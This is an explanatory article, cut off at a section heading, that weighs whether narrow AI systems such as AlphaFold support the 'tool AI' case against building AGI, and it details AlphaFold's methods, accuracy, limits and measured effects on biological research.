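# Scientific breakthroughs by narrow AI systems as evidence for a future built on tool AI

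## What is tool AI, and what are the breakthroughs said to prove?

AlphaFold is a computer program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It was built by Google DeepMind, the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London that Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs. The biographical note to Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, credits the second version, AlphaFold 2, with solving a fifty-year grand challenge in 2020. Nielsen (2023), a more detached observer, called AlphaFold the biggest success of AI in science up to that point in *How is AI impacting science?* No human can do what AlphaFold does with anything like its speed and accuracy. But it can do only that one task, and cannot hold a conversation, plan an experiment or order a reagent. It takes in a sequence, returns a set of coordinates and stops, and it has no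 goals of its own to pursue between requests.

Systems like this have become evidence in a dispute about where AI development should go. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an autonomous, general system that roughly matches or exceeds human experts. Some also aim to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans in practically every domain. A group of scientists and campaigners, whose favourite example is AlphaFold, argues that people can get most of the promised benefits from "tool AI" instead. Tool AI stays under human direction because it lacks at least one of high capability, generality and autonomy.

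### How the systems learn

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote. Most modern AI instead uses neural networks, which *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) briefly describes. A neural network is a mathematical structure containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what output it produces from a given input. To find good weights, a process called training, the computer runs the network on an example, calculates a score (the "loss") for how far the output is from the desired one, changes the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. AlphaFold was trained on proteins whose shapes experimenters had already worked out.

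In reinforcement learning, a program learns without worked examples. It tries something, receives a reward or none, and training makes the rewarded choices more likely. DeepMind used this method in AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Because so much human knowledge exists as text, it can also answer questions and write computer code. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers. A system with a high score can handle problems like those in the set but may do worse on other kinds.

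Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights why it gives a particular answer. Aguirre counts this opacity among the reasons to worry about AI, but it applies to AlphaFold as much as to chatbots. AlphaFold is easy to control despite this, because its only output is a protein structure.

Most of the evidence comes from six Google DeepMind systems. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. GNoME (2023) predicts which hypothetical crystals would be stable, using a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between points such as atoms. GraphCast (2023) uses a related network on a grid of points around the globe to forecast the weather up to ten days ahead. AlphaDev (2023) used reinforcement learning to search for faster sequences of processor instructions for routine jobs such as sorting a list. FunSearch uses a large language model to write short programs and software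 called an evaluator to score each one automatically. The best programs can then serve as starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve (2025) extends that method to longer programs and a wider range of problems in mathematics and computing.

Because FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both contain a general-purpose model, the word "narrow" fits them less well than it fits the other four.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

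Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In his essay, he replaces the usual loose definition of AGI, "human-level AI", with three properties whose initials spell AGI. Autonomy is how far a system can go without a person deciding the next step. Generality is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks. Intelligence, which other writers call capability, is competence at cognitive tasks. He defines full AGI as a system with all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

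He places the danger where the three properties overlap. He argues that their combination is what makes humans so effective, and that a machine with all three could take over a person's whole role, while today's software takes over only parts of it. If one property is missing, a human has to supply it. For example, someone must choose which protein to give AlphaFold and decide what to do with the answer.

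In *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sorts systems by how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and high capability. The least worrying have only one, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable at one game). Systems with two are more widely useful but riskier, and he expects them to take serious effort to manage. He argues that only systems with all three should stay closed off, behind what he calls the "gates". Tools can still hurt people, but he compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in use, rather than a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature.

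This leaves room for far more than narrow systems like AlphaFold. Aguirre includes "oracles", capable systems that answer questions but take no action, and general systems that work at human level without exceeding it. He also includes composite systems, in which several AI components and ordinary software work together under human supervision. Such a composite could be both highly general and highly capable, even if no single component came near AGI. It would then fully have two of his three properties, and whether it remained a tool would depend on limiting the third, autonomy.

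Aguirre sets two requirements for control. People must be closely involved in what the system does and must not hand over the important decisions. Where a system acts by itself, there must be a guarantee that limits what it can do, by which he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. For AI, he hopes to rely on formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a given property, such as that a human can always shut it down. He grants that such proofs are now feasible only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and calls the plan to extend them very ambitious.

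### Tegmark's "95% AI" and the Foresight scenario

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, has done the most to bring the argument to a wide audience. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He claims it can do almost everything people are currently excited about using AI for, and lists medicine, road safety, the climate, cheaper goods and education. His first piece of evidence is that tool AI had "just won the Nobel Prize for its potential to revolutionize medicine". He means the 2024 chemistry prize, half of which went to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold. The committee honoured them for predicting protein structures, and Tegmark added the much larger claim about revolutionizing medicine.

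A month later he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reported. He asked who in the audience wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many hands went up. He then asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete, and saw none. Neither question addressed the point in dispute, which is whether people can get the benefits they want without the AI they fear.

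When he returned in 2025, he called the alternative the "95% AI". Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025) is a machine-written account based on a machine-made transcript, so it is a guide to the outline of the talk but not to his exact words. According to this account, he said that 95 per cent of Americans prefer problem-solving tools to superintelligence. He called Aguirre's three properties "superpowers" and described the 95% AI as tools with one or two of them, giving AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples.

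Unlike Aguirre's scheme, Tegmark's 2024 definition doesn't mention narrowness or autonomy. An autonomous agent would count as a tool if someone could control it, and AGI fails to qualify only because nobody yet knows how to control it. Tool AI is therefore controllable by definition, and the open question is which systems qualify. Aguirre sorts systems by properties that an outsider can at least try to observe, and then has to show that the ones on the safe side are in fact controllable. His scheme is more useful for judging what AlphaFold and the others prove.

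The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, turned the idea into a scenario in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it as one half of a project called *AI Pathways*, after interviews and rounds of comment with thirteen contributors, including Aguirre. In the scenario, which runs to 2035, developers scale up powerful, controllable systems with limited agency, built to assist people rather than act for themselves, and these systems deliver many of the benefits usually associated with AGI. The Foresight Institute presents this as a plausible future for others to criticise and test, and says that it is neither a prediction nor an endorsement. The scenario therefore adds no evidence that tools would suffice, though it gives a more concrete picture of what that would involve.

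The campaign has continued with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which describes a "race to replace" people as one of two possible paths. Its signatories range from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. Aguirre has followed his essay with a series, *A Better Path for AI*. He argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the series, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026).

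### The argument, step by step

None of these writers sets the reasoning out in numbered form, but it comes to four premises:

1. Narrow systems have made major scientific and technical advances.
2. They made them without general agency, that is, without the ability to choose and pursue goals across many domains.
3. The same pattern extends to most of what people want from AI.
4. Systems of this kind stay controllable.

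If all four hold, humanity can have most of what it wants from AI without building AGI.

The first premise is a matter of record for each system. The second is true of the software, but people supplied the agency it lacked. Researchers at DeepMind picked the problem, gathered the data, defined a good answer and judged the results. Aguirre is content with that division of labour. In *Engineering the future*, he writes that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has nuclear physicists and should give them, along with biologists and chemists, more powerful instruments. But wherever a person has to choose the next question or run the next experiment, the work goes no faster than people can do it.

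The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is an extrapolation. The six systems are well known because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often a narrow approach fails. They also differ from some of the systems on Tegmark's list. A tutor that can teach any child any subject needs considerable generality, and a car that drives itself needs autonomy. AlphaFold has neither, so its success is weak evidence about tutors or cars. Both fit within Aguirre's open territory, but the evidence for them must come from other kinds of systems. There is also a rival view that general agents will be more useful than narrow tools, both for science and for everything else.

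DeepMind planned from the start to build general intelligence first. Hassabis recalls in McDowell (2026) that its 2010 pitch to investors had two steps, to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else. He too speaks of AI as "the ultimate tool for science", but the laboratory that provides the best evidence for the tool path is pursuing AGI. Its results can still support Aguirre's and Tegmark's conclusion, even if the people who produced them reject it. But because they came from a laboratory pursuing AGI, it is harder to say how many such results there would have been without AGI laboratories and the money that the hope of AGI attracts.

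Aguirre is more guarded about the fourth premise than his slogans suggest. He calls tool AI "probably, in principle" manageable, provided the systems stay comparable in power to the most advanced ones at the time he was writing, March 2025. He also lists harms that tools could cause while working as intended, including help with chemical weapons, mass impersonation, job losses and personalised manipulation. An older debate concerns whether commercial pressure would turn tools into agents.

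### Three conclusions of different strength

People who cite AlphaFold may be drawing any of three conclusions. The most modest is that narrow systems can make discoveries. One confirmed case establishes this, and confirming a case mainly means checking that the result was new and correct.

A stronger conclusion is that narrow systems can speed up whole sciences. No single result could show this. If predicting a protein's shape used to take up only a small part of the time needed to develop a drug, making the prediction instant barely shortens the total, because laboratory work and clinical trials still take up most of it. The evidence would have to show faster progress across a field, such as more working drugs or better materials in use, and give some reason to think that this progress would not have come as soon without the AI.

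The strongest conclusion is in Aguirre's chapter, where he claims that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". This compares what tools deliver with what AGI would deliver, which nobody has observed. The claim also depends on what "almost" leaves out. Aguirre says part of the answer is that the cure for all diseases and immortality will take longer to arrive without AGI, and he acknowledges that this is a real drawback. People often support this conclusion with evidence for the modest one, that narrow systems can make discoveries. A talk can move from a Nobel Prize for protein structures to an end to disease in a few sentences, though the prize is direct evidence only for the modest conclusion.

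### The cost of waiting

Aguirre also argues that even if AGI offers some enormous benefit that tools can never provide, humanity would not lose it by waiting. People could build AGI once someone finds a way to guarantee its safety, and almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards, whereas a mistake made in haste might be permanent. He adds that even the best medical advances would be worth little if instability caused by AI led to a global war or the collapse of society.

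The trade-off can be written down, although Aguirre does not do so. Let *D* be the value lost for each year of delay and *n* the number of years. Let *L* be the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and *r* the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of that catastrophe. Waiting is the better choice when

*r* × *L* > *n* × *D*.

Those who believe that AGI threatens human extinction take *L* to be so large that even a small *r* justifies waiting. But *r* is only the part of the risk from AGI that waiting removes, and it shrinks towards zero if the delay brings no progress on safety or if someone else builds AGI in the meantime. This is why Aguirre emphasizes enforcement, including legal caps on the computing power that developers may use.

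The scientific breakthroughs bear directly on *D* in this calculation, but not on *r* or *L*. The more that tools can deliver, the less we lose with each year without AGI.

*D* is hard to estimate, and Tegmark says little about its size when he writes that another couple of decades would be worth the wait. About 60 million people die every year, so more than a billion would die in two decades. AGI might have prevented many of those deaths or hardly any. If it would have prevented many, Aguirre's "almost everyone" is true only if it includes future generations.

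Both men argue for a delay, not a permanent renunciation. Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful and more independent systems, provided it does so deliberately and knows how to do it safely. The experts Foresight interviewed seem to have held similar views. Nearly all of them preferred the tool future, at least for the near term, according to a passage from the scenario that a reader quoted under the Foresight Institute's announcement. The same reader had found little support for banning AI agents in surveys of two online forums; on one of them, only one of 39 respondents chose a ban. Someone from the project replied that the interviewees had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution that kept the option of AGI open, and that they might have answered very differently if asked about locking in tool AI forever.

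## How does AlphaFold work, and how accurate is it?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists call the order of the amino acids the protein's sequence and write it as a string of letters. In the cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Researchers can find the shape with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, but this takes months to years for a single protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports that researchers had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

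AlphaFold predicts the missing structures, including the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. It does not explain how a protein folds, including the order in which parts of the chain move into place and the forces that move them. People cause confusion by using the phrase "protein folding problem" for both predicting the structure and explaining the folding. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, a 2026 article on the break-up of the AlphaFold team, describes the problem AlphaFold solved as how amino acids fold into complex shapes. But the challenge AlphaFold 2 met, mainly for single proteins, was predicting the finished structure.

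### From sequence to structure

To make a prediction, AlphaFold first uses standard software to search large databases for proteins whose sequences resemble the one the user supplied. These are often versions of the same protein in other species. One of the databases, custom-made for AlphaFold, covers 2.2 billion sequences. The software lines up the related proteins in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein in each row and one position along the chain in each column. If experimenters have already solved the structure of a related protein, AlphaFold can use that as a template, but it often does well without one.

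The alignment matters because evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape in it. Suppose that positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein, and that one carries a positive charge and the other a negative charge, so they attract. A mutation that makes both charges negative would push the two positions apart and might ruin the protein. Natural selection tends to remove such a mutation unless a second one, at the other position, restores the attraction. Across many species, columns 20 and 75 of the alignment will tend to change together. Finding two columns that change together therefore suggests that the positions are in contact, even if they are far apart along the chain. But two positions may also vary together only because each of them touches a third.

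Biologists used this clue long before AlphaFold, with statistical formulas they had chosen themselves. Jumper and colleagues instead had the network learn how to use it. During training, they hid or altered random letters in the alignment and had the network restore them, which it does better if it learns which positions vary together.

AlphaFold 2 processes the alignment in a part of the network called the Evoformer. The Evoformer also keeps a second table, in addition to the alignment, with an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. Each entry is a set of numbers that encodes how the two positions relate. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks updates both tables. Evidence from the alignment changes the pair entries, which then influence how the network processes the alignment in its next step. This allows a weak hint that two positions are in contact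 to gain or lose support as the rest of the structure becomes clearer.

The pair entries also have to fit together in space. For any three positions *i*, *j* and *k*, the distances between them must satisfy

*d*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*k*, *j*).

If *i* lies 5 ångströms from *k*, and *k* lies 6 from *j*, then *i* and *j* can be at most 11 apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) Jumper and colleagues arranged AlphaFold's updates in triangles, so that the entries for two sides help to revise the entry for the third. The network learned this consistency from examples rather than from a programmed rule.

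The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves them into place over several rounds. It doesn't have to keep the chain connected along the way, so it can adjust every part at once. At the end, a conventional physics program removes errors such as impossible bond angles, but this doesn't make the structure measurably more accurate.

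AlphaFold then runs its output through the same network again, which its designers call recycling. To see how a prediction develops, they read out an intermediate structure after each of the 48 blocks in each of four passes, for 192 structures in all. For one protein, LmrP, the network had the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly all of the blocks. These intermediate structures are stages in a computation, and there is no reason to think the real protein folds through the same sequence of shapes.

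Along with the structure, AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for "predicted local distance difference test". The test compares the distances between neighbouring atoms in a prediction with the same distances in the experimental structure. The network learned to forecast how well each part of its prediction would score on this test by training on proteins with known experimental structures. For a protein without one, users have only the forecast. Across 10,795 protein chains, the forecast and actual scores had a correlation of 0.76.

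### What the Protein Data Bank contributed

Every experimental structure used to train AlphaFold came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers deposit the structures they have solved. AlphaFold 2 trained on entries released up to the end of April 2018. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores in Google's specialised chips, a modest effort compared with the decades of laboratory work that had produced the structures.

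Jumper and colleagues created extra training data by having a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of those and real structures, which improved accuracy considerably. But the predictions contained no new measurements, so they could not teach AlphaFold about kinds of structure that the archive lacks.

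The archive also determined what counts as a correct prediction. AlphaFold's developers say it produces the structure most likely to appear as part of a Protein Data Bank entry. This can help with the many proteins that bind a metal ion or small molecule. AlphaFold often predicts the right shape for the protein even though the ion or molecule isn't in its input, because similar proteins in the archive had one. But it can also cause errors when a protein behaves differently from its relatives in the archive.

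AlphaFold 2 depends on the sequence databases too. Its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 improves it little. A protein with few known relatives, such as one from an unusual virus, is therefore harder to predict, even if its shape is simple.

### The blind test of 2020

The main evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers ask experimenters for proteins whose structures they have solved or are about to solve but have not published, so that nobody can train on the answers. Research groups receive only the sequences and submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a structure picked at random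 from new entries in the archive would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

*Before and after AlphaFold2* recounts that DeepMind had already won CASP in 2018 with the original AlphaFold, which predicted distances between amino acids and then fitted a structure to them. DeepMind entered a completely different model in CASP14, in the summer of 2020.

Assessors use two main measures of error, both usually based on one carbon atom per amino acid, the alpha carbon. One is the root-mean-square deviation. After laying the prediction over the experimental structure, they take the distance *d* between each atom's predicted and actual position and calculate

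r.m.s.d. = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*).

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one misplaced loop can spoil the figure for a good prediction. The global distance test (GDT) is more forgiving. It averages four percentages, the shares of atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

A prediction with 70, 90, 98 and 100 per cent of its atoms inside those limits would score 89.5 out of 100.

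AlphaFold 2's median error at CASP14 was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. These figures cover 87 protein domains (compact units, of which a large protein may have several) and exclude the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each. With all atoms counted, including the side chains that stick out from the backbone, the medians were 1.5 and 3.5 Å. Groups were ranked by standardised GDT scores, which measure how far each group was above the average. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* puts AlphaFold 2's score at two to three times the runner-up's, depending on the class of target.

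Jumper and colleagues also ran the model on 3,144 chains that had entered the archive after the training cut-off and had no close match in the training set. The median error was 1.46 Å, so the CASP result was not due to the choice of targets, and AlphaFold was not simply reproducing structures from its training set. This strongly supports the claim that a narrow system can make a major scientific advance.

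### Confident predictions against experimental data

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested some scientists' suggestion that AlphaFold's predictions might be as good as experimental structures, or better where the experimental data were unclear. X-ray crystallography produces a map of where the electrons in a crystal are concentrated, and researchers then build a model of the atoms to fit the map. The team compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with 102 of these maps. They had made the maps with help from AlphaFold and without looking at the models in the archive, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

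The archived models fitted the maps far better, with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap came from gentle distortion across the whole protein, or from domains with the right shape but at the wrong angle. Bending the predictions to remove these differences raised the correlation only to 0.67.

They also measured how error varied with pLDDT. For comparison, they used pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, since proteins flex and even two good experiments give slightly different structures.

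| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Positions more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experiments on the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is clearly informative, but even in the top band one position in ten was off by more than the width of an atom. Among side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70, about 20 per cent pointed a different way from the archived model and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the experimental data. For the paired experiments, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. Clear contradictions were just as common among the amino acids that the original experimenters had singled out for discussion (53 of 733, or 7 per cent).

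How much this matters depends on the use. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket. The sample was also easier for AlphaFold than the full range of human proteins. In the sample, 86 per cent of amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36 per cent across all human proteins.

### AlphaFold 3 and complexes

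Proteins mostly function in contact with other molecules. AlphaFold 2 left these molecules out, and a version called AlphaFold-Multimer included only other proteins. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the method to complexes that include DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. Small molecules that bind to proteins are called ligands, and they include many drugs.

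AlphaFold 3 relies less on the alignment, passing information from it into the pair table early on and doing most of its processing there. The larger change is in how it produces coordinates. AlphaFold 2's structure module worked with pieces shaped like amino acids, which doesn't work for arbitrary drug molecules. AlphaFold 3 works with individual atoms and uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the researchers added random noise to the atom positions of known structures and had the network recover the originals. With a little noise, the network learned local chemistry, such as bond lengths, and with a lot of noise, it learned the overall arrangement. To make a prediction, AlphaFold 3 starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

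Because the start is random, each run can give a different answer, and AlphaFold 3 ranks the answers by its own confidence. For antibodies bound to their targets, the top-ranked answer was still improving after 1,000 runs. On a set of 428 proteins with ligands, AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed conventional docking programs, even though those programs were given the solved protein structure to fit the ligand into. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 per cent of ligands within 2 Å in a later version of that test.

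Abramson and colleagues colour the predicted structure of Protein Data Bank entry 7T82, a complex of several protein chains, by AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT. Blue marks scores above 90, cyan 70 to 90, yellow 50 to 70 and orange below 50. The helices and sheets inside each chain score high, the surfaces where chains meet score in the middle, and the loose tails at the ends of the chains score low. A biologist could reasonably use the blue parts to look for known proteins that resemble this one, but should ignore the predicted path of the tails. Their low scores may mean that AlphaFold failed there, or that the real tails have no fixed shape. *Seasonal effects decouple SARS-CoV-2 haplotypes worldwide*, a study that used AlphaFold 2 on viral proteins, treats a pLDDT below 60 as a fairly strong sign that a region has no fixed shape.

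pLDDT is a local score, so high values inside two chains do not show that the chains sit correctly relative to each other. For that, AlphaFold provides a separate estimate for every pair of positions, the predicted aligned error. In 7T82 it indicates high confidence in how the pink chain meets the grey one and how the blue meets the orange, and the experimental structure bears out both contacts. It indicates little confidence in how the pink chain lies against the orange and the blue, and there the prediction is wrong. Someone who looked only at the blue colouring within each chain could trust an overall arrangement that is partly false, although AlphaFold had flagged the problem.

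### Disorder, movement and mutations

Many proteins have stretches with no stable shape. AlphaFold 2 shows these as long, loose ribbons that experienced users recognise easily. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, which can instead produce compact, plausible structure where none exists. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions, which show these stretches as ribbons, to the training data. The false structure that remains usually has very low confidence scores.

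Other proteins switch between shapes as they work. Cereblon, part of the machinery that marks unwanted proteins for destruction, is open when empty and closes around certain ligands. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten separate samples of the empty protein. The archive holds mostly static structures, and running the model repeatedly does not recover the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. Researchers have had some success getting earlier versions to predict other shapes by giving them only part of the alignment.

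Mutations are difficult for a related reason. Many inherited diseases come from a change to a single amino acid. This changes one letter of the protein's sequence but leaves the hundreds or thousands of related sequences in the alignment the same, so the prediction may hardly change even if the real protein becomes unstable. One response, *MoDAFold*, combines AlphaFold 2's structures of the normal and mutant proteins with a physical simulation of how the atoms move.

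### Do the models learn physics?

Programs like AlphaFold 3, which predict a protein and its partner together, are called co-folding models. They could score well on standard tests because they have learned why molecules attract and repel, or because they have memorised which ligands sit in which pockets. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) tested which by altering the amino acids lining a binding site, or chemical groups on the ligand, so that the two should no longer fit. A model that had learned the physics would move the ligand elsewhere. The models often left it in place despite clashing atoms or unfavourable charges, though in some cases they moved it part of the way out.

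*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* uses a benchmark of real, unaltered complexes called Runs N' Poses. It sorts them by their similarity to the training data, and accuracy falls as similarity does. Earlier tests had usually counted a protein as new if it shared less than 40 per cent of its sequence with the training proteins. That filter was too weak, since a protein with an unfamiliar sequence can still bind a familiar ligand in a familiar way. The best predictor of difficulty was how closely the bound ligand's shape and chemistry matched those in the training set. A modified model, Boltz-1x, steers the diffusion away from physically impossible structures and largely eliminates them, but its accuracy still declines on unfamiliar complexes, so enforcing physical rules does not appear to teach the model where a new ligand binds.

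Some newer evidence is more favourable. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested models on new structures of the enzyme Mac1, including many with ligands unlike those in training. AlphaFold 3 placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its true position in 449 of 489 cases, or 92 per cent. A docking program given the enzyme's structure did so in 80 per cent. AlphaFold 3 did well with unfamiliar ligands, but they all bind to one enzyme, and a ligand can have its centre in the right place while facing the wrong way.

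The results are compatible if the models can handle a new ligand in a well-known pocket but struggle with new ways of binding. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* suggests this, since co-folding generally beat docking but had trouble with new binding poses. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports that docking did better than co-folding on short protein fragments. On complexes chosen to avoid overlap with the training data, the docking program HADDOCK's first answer was high-quality in 73.7 per cent of cases, while every co-folding model did substantially worse than it had on an older test set. However, HADDOCK had the advantage of starting from proteins already in their bound shape, which someone studying a new complex would not have.

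This is a serious limit for drug discovery, which often seeks new ways of binding. More experiments are one remedy. In August 2026, the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with ligands, on which developers can test their models (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

### CASP16 and CASP17

Structure predictions for single proteins have little room left to improve. At CASP16, in 2024, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) saw barely any room for improvement in the backbone, though local details could still be wrong. The share of backbones within 1 Å of experiment has stopped rising over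 the last three rounds. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues take this as a sign that predictions are reaching the limit of what experiments can measure.

Progress on complexes has slowed well short of any such limit. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30 per cent of the targets in this category were very hard, especially antibodies bound to antigens, and that each group got only about a quarter of those right. Most groups built their entries around AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, so they largely shared AlphaFold's weaknesses. The CASP organisers concluded that deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA and DNA, and that both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

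The organisers designed CASP17, in 2026, around these failures, seeking out antibody complexes, ligands, RNA, proteins with few relatives and proteins that take several shapes. CASP registered 269 groups, and the results conference opened in Rome on 30 November. The same day, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best of the structures they produce. The news came from the Tianjin centre itself, and the report gives rankings but no accuracy figures. A first place does not show that predictions have become reliable in a category where every group did badly in 2024.

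## What has AlphaFold changed in biology and medicine?

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, opened a free online database of predicted structures, so most biologists never had to run the program themselves. The database began with 365,000 structures, including almost all human proteins, and a year later it held more than 200 million. By 2026 the total was 240 million, according to TechBriefly's *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026). The economists Hill and Stein explain in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) that DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons and very long proteins because they needed too much computing.

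*AlphaFold*, DeepMind's review of the program's first five years (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), reports over 3 million users in more than 190 countries, including a million in low- and middle-income countries. These figures measure access and don't distinguish a laboratory that relies on the database every day from a student who looked up one protein. The review also estimates that matching the database by experiment would take hundreds of millions of years of work, but no one would have tried to solve all those structures, and a predicted structure is weaker evidence than an experimental one.

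DeepMind also reports that over 30 per cent of AlphaFold-related research aims to understand disease. An outside count by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, is much lower. They used the subject labels that medical librarians attach to papers, and found disease labels on 9.4 per cent of the papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly and 14.8 per cent of those linked to it through other papers, compared with about 24 per cent for structural biology in general. DeepMind doesn't define its figure, so the two counts may measure different things.

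### Do researchers who use AlphaFold produce more?

The broadest attempt so far to measure AlphaFold's effect on scientists' output is a study by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab (IGL), which advises governments on innovation policy. DeepMind supported the study, and IGL says on its *AI in Science* web page that it kept full control of the methodology, analysis and report. DeepMind calls the study independent in its review without mentioning that support.

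The team followed researchers and laboratories from 2018 to early 2025, treating a citation of AlphaFold 2 as a sign of adoption. They compared adopters with structural biologists in general, and with people who had adopted other prominent advances of the same period, both AI and non-AI. For a fairer comparison, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on publication history, discipline, location and work on COVID-19. They then compared how each group's output changed after adoption, a method called difference-in-differences.

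Researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold 2 deposited 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank than the baseline, and their structures tended to be less similar to known ones. Individual researchers published only 2.5 per cent more papers and laboratories 5.1 per cent more, though the laboratory figure was only marginally significant. Other recent advances were associated with similar gains. Papers building on AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, but adopters had no such increase in clinical citations.

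Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot establish cause from these associations. Well-funded or ambitious laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold sooner and would have produced more anyway. This is a serious worry because the increases in citations were similar whether papers used AlphaFold or only mentioned it as background. If AlphaFold were responsible, the people who used it should have gained more. The number of papers a laboratory published fits that expectation better, with an increase of 11.5 per cent among laboratories that used AlphaFold in their methods.

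Hill and Stein's results give another reason for caution. They counted the protein structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and structures from the COVID-19 virus, and found that the rate barely changed when AlphaFold arrived. If a quarter of depositors had adopted AlphaFold, it had made each of them 45 per cent more productive, and everyone else had carried on as before, total deposits would have risen by about 11 per cent. Hill and Stein saw at most a slight rise. Perhaps the true effect is smaller than IGL's estimate, or few depositors adopted AlphaFold, or output fell elsewhere. They also cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, which favours the first explanation.

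### How experimenters use the predictions

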